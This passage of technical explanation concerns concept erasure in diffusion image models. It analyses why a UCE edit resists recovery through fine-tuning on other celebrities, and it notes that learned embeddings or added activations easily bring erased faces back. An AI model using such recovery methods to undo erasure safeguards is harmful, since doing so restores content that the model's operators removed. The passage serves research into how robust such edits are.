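Learned embeddings and added activations each bring erased objects back easily after a UCE edit, which leaves the model's layers for drawing them unchanged. But 1,000 steps of training on other celebrities restored almost nothing. Suriyakumar and colleagues suggest that UCE is robust because it maps the name directly to a more general concept, such as "a celebrity".

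The algebra supports this. After a UCE edit, the matrices $W_K$ and $W_V$ return nearly the same output for "Andrew Garfield" as for the anchor. The rest of the denoiser can then hardly tell the two apart, so no amount of training there will make the name produce that face without making the anchor produce it too. Only a change to $W_K$ and $W_V$ can separate them again. Training on other prompts with embeddings $c_j$ changes such a matrix by a sum of terms $g_jc_j^T$, where $g_j$ is a correction that suits prompt $j$. The output for the erased name $c$ therefore changes by

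$$\sum_j g_j\,(c_j^Tc).$$

The name shares something with the other names, so this sum isn't zero. But each $g_j$ improves the picture of somebody else, and there is no reason for their combination to lead to Andrew Garfield. The separation isn't perfect, because other words in the prompt also carry some information about the name, which may be why a few celebrities returned.

An edit can therefore hold up under ordinary further training because it cleanly cut the link from the person's name, even though the model can still draw the person. The return of a concept after ESD shows that the model could still draw it and that the link was easy to repair. Fine-tuning on other images can expose a trace, but when nothing comes back, as with UCE, researchers still have to test the drawing layers directly.
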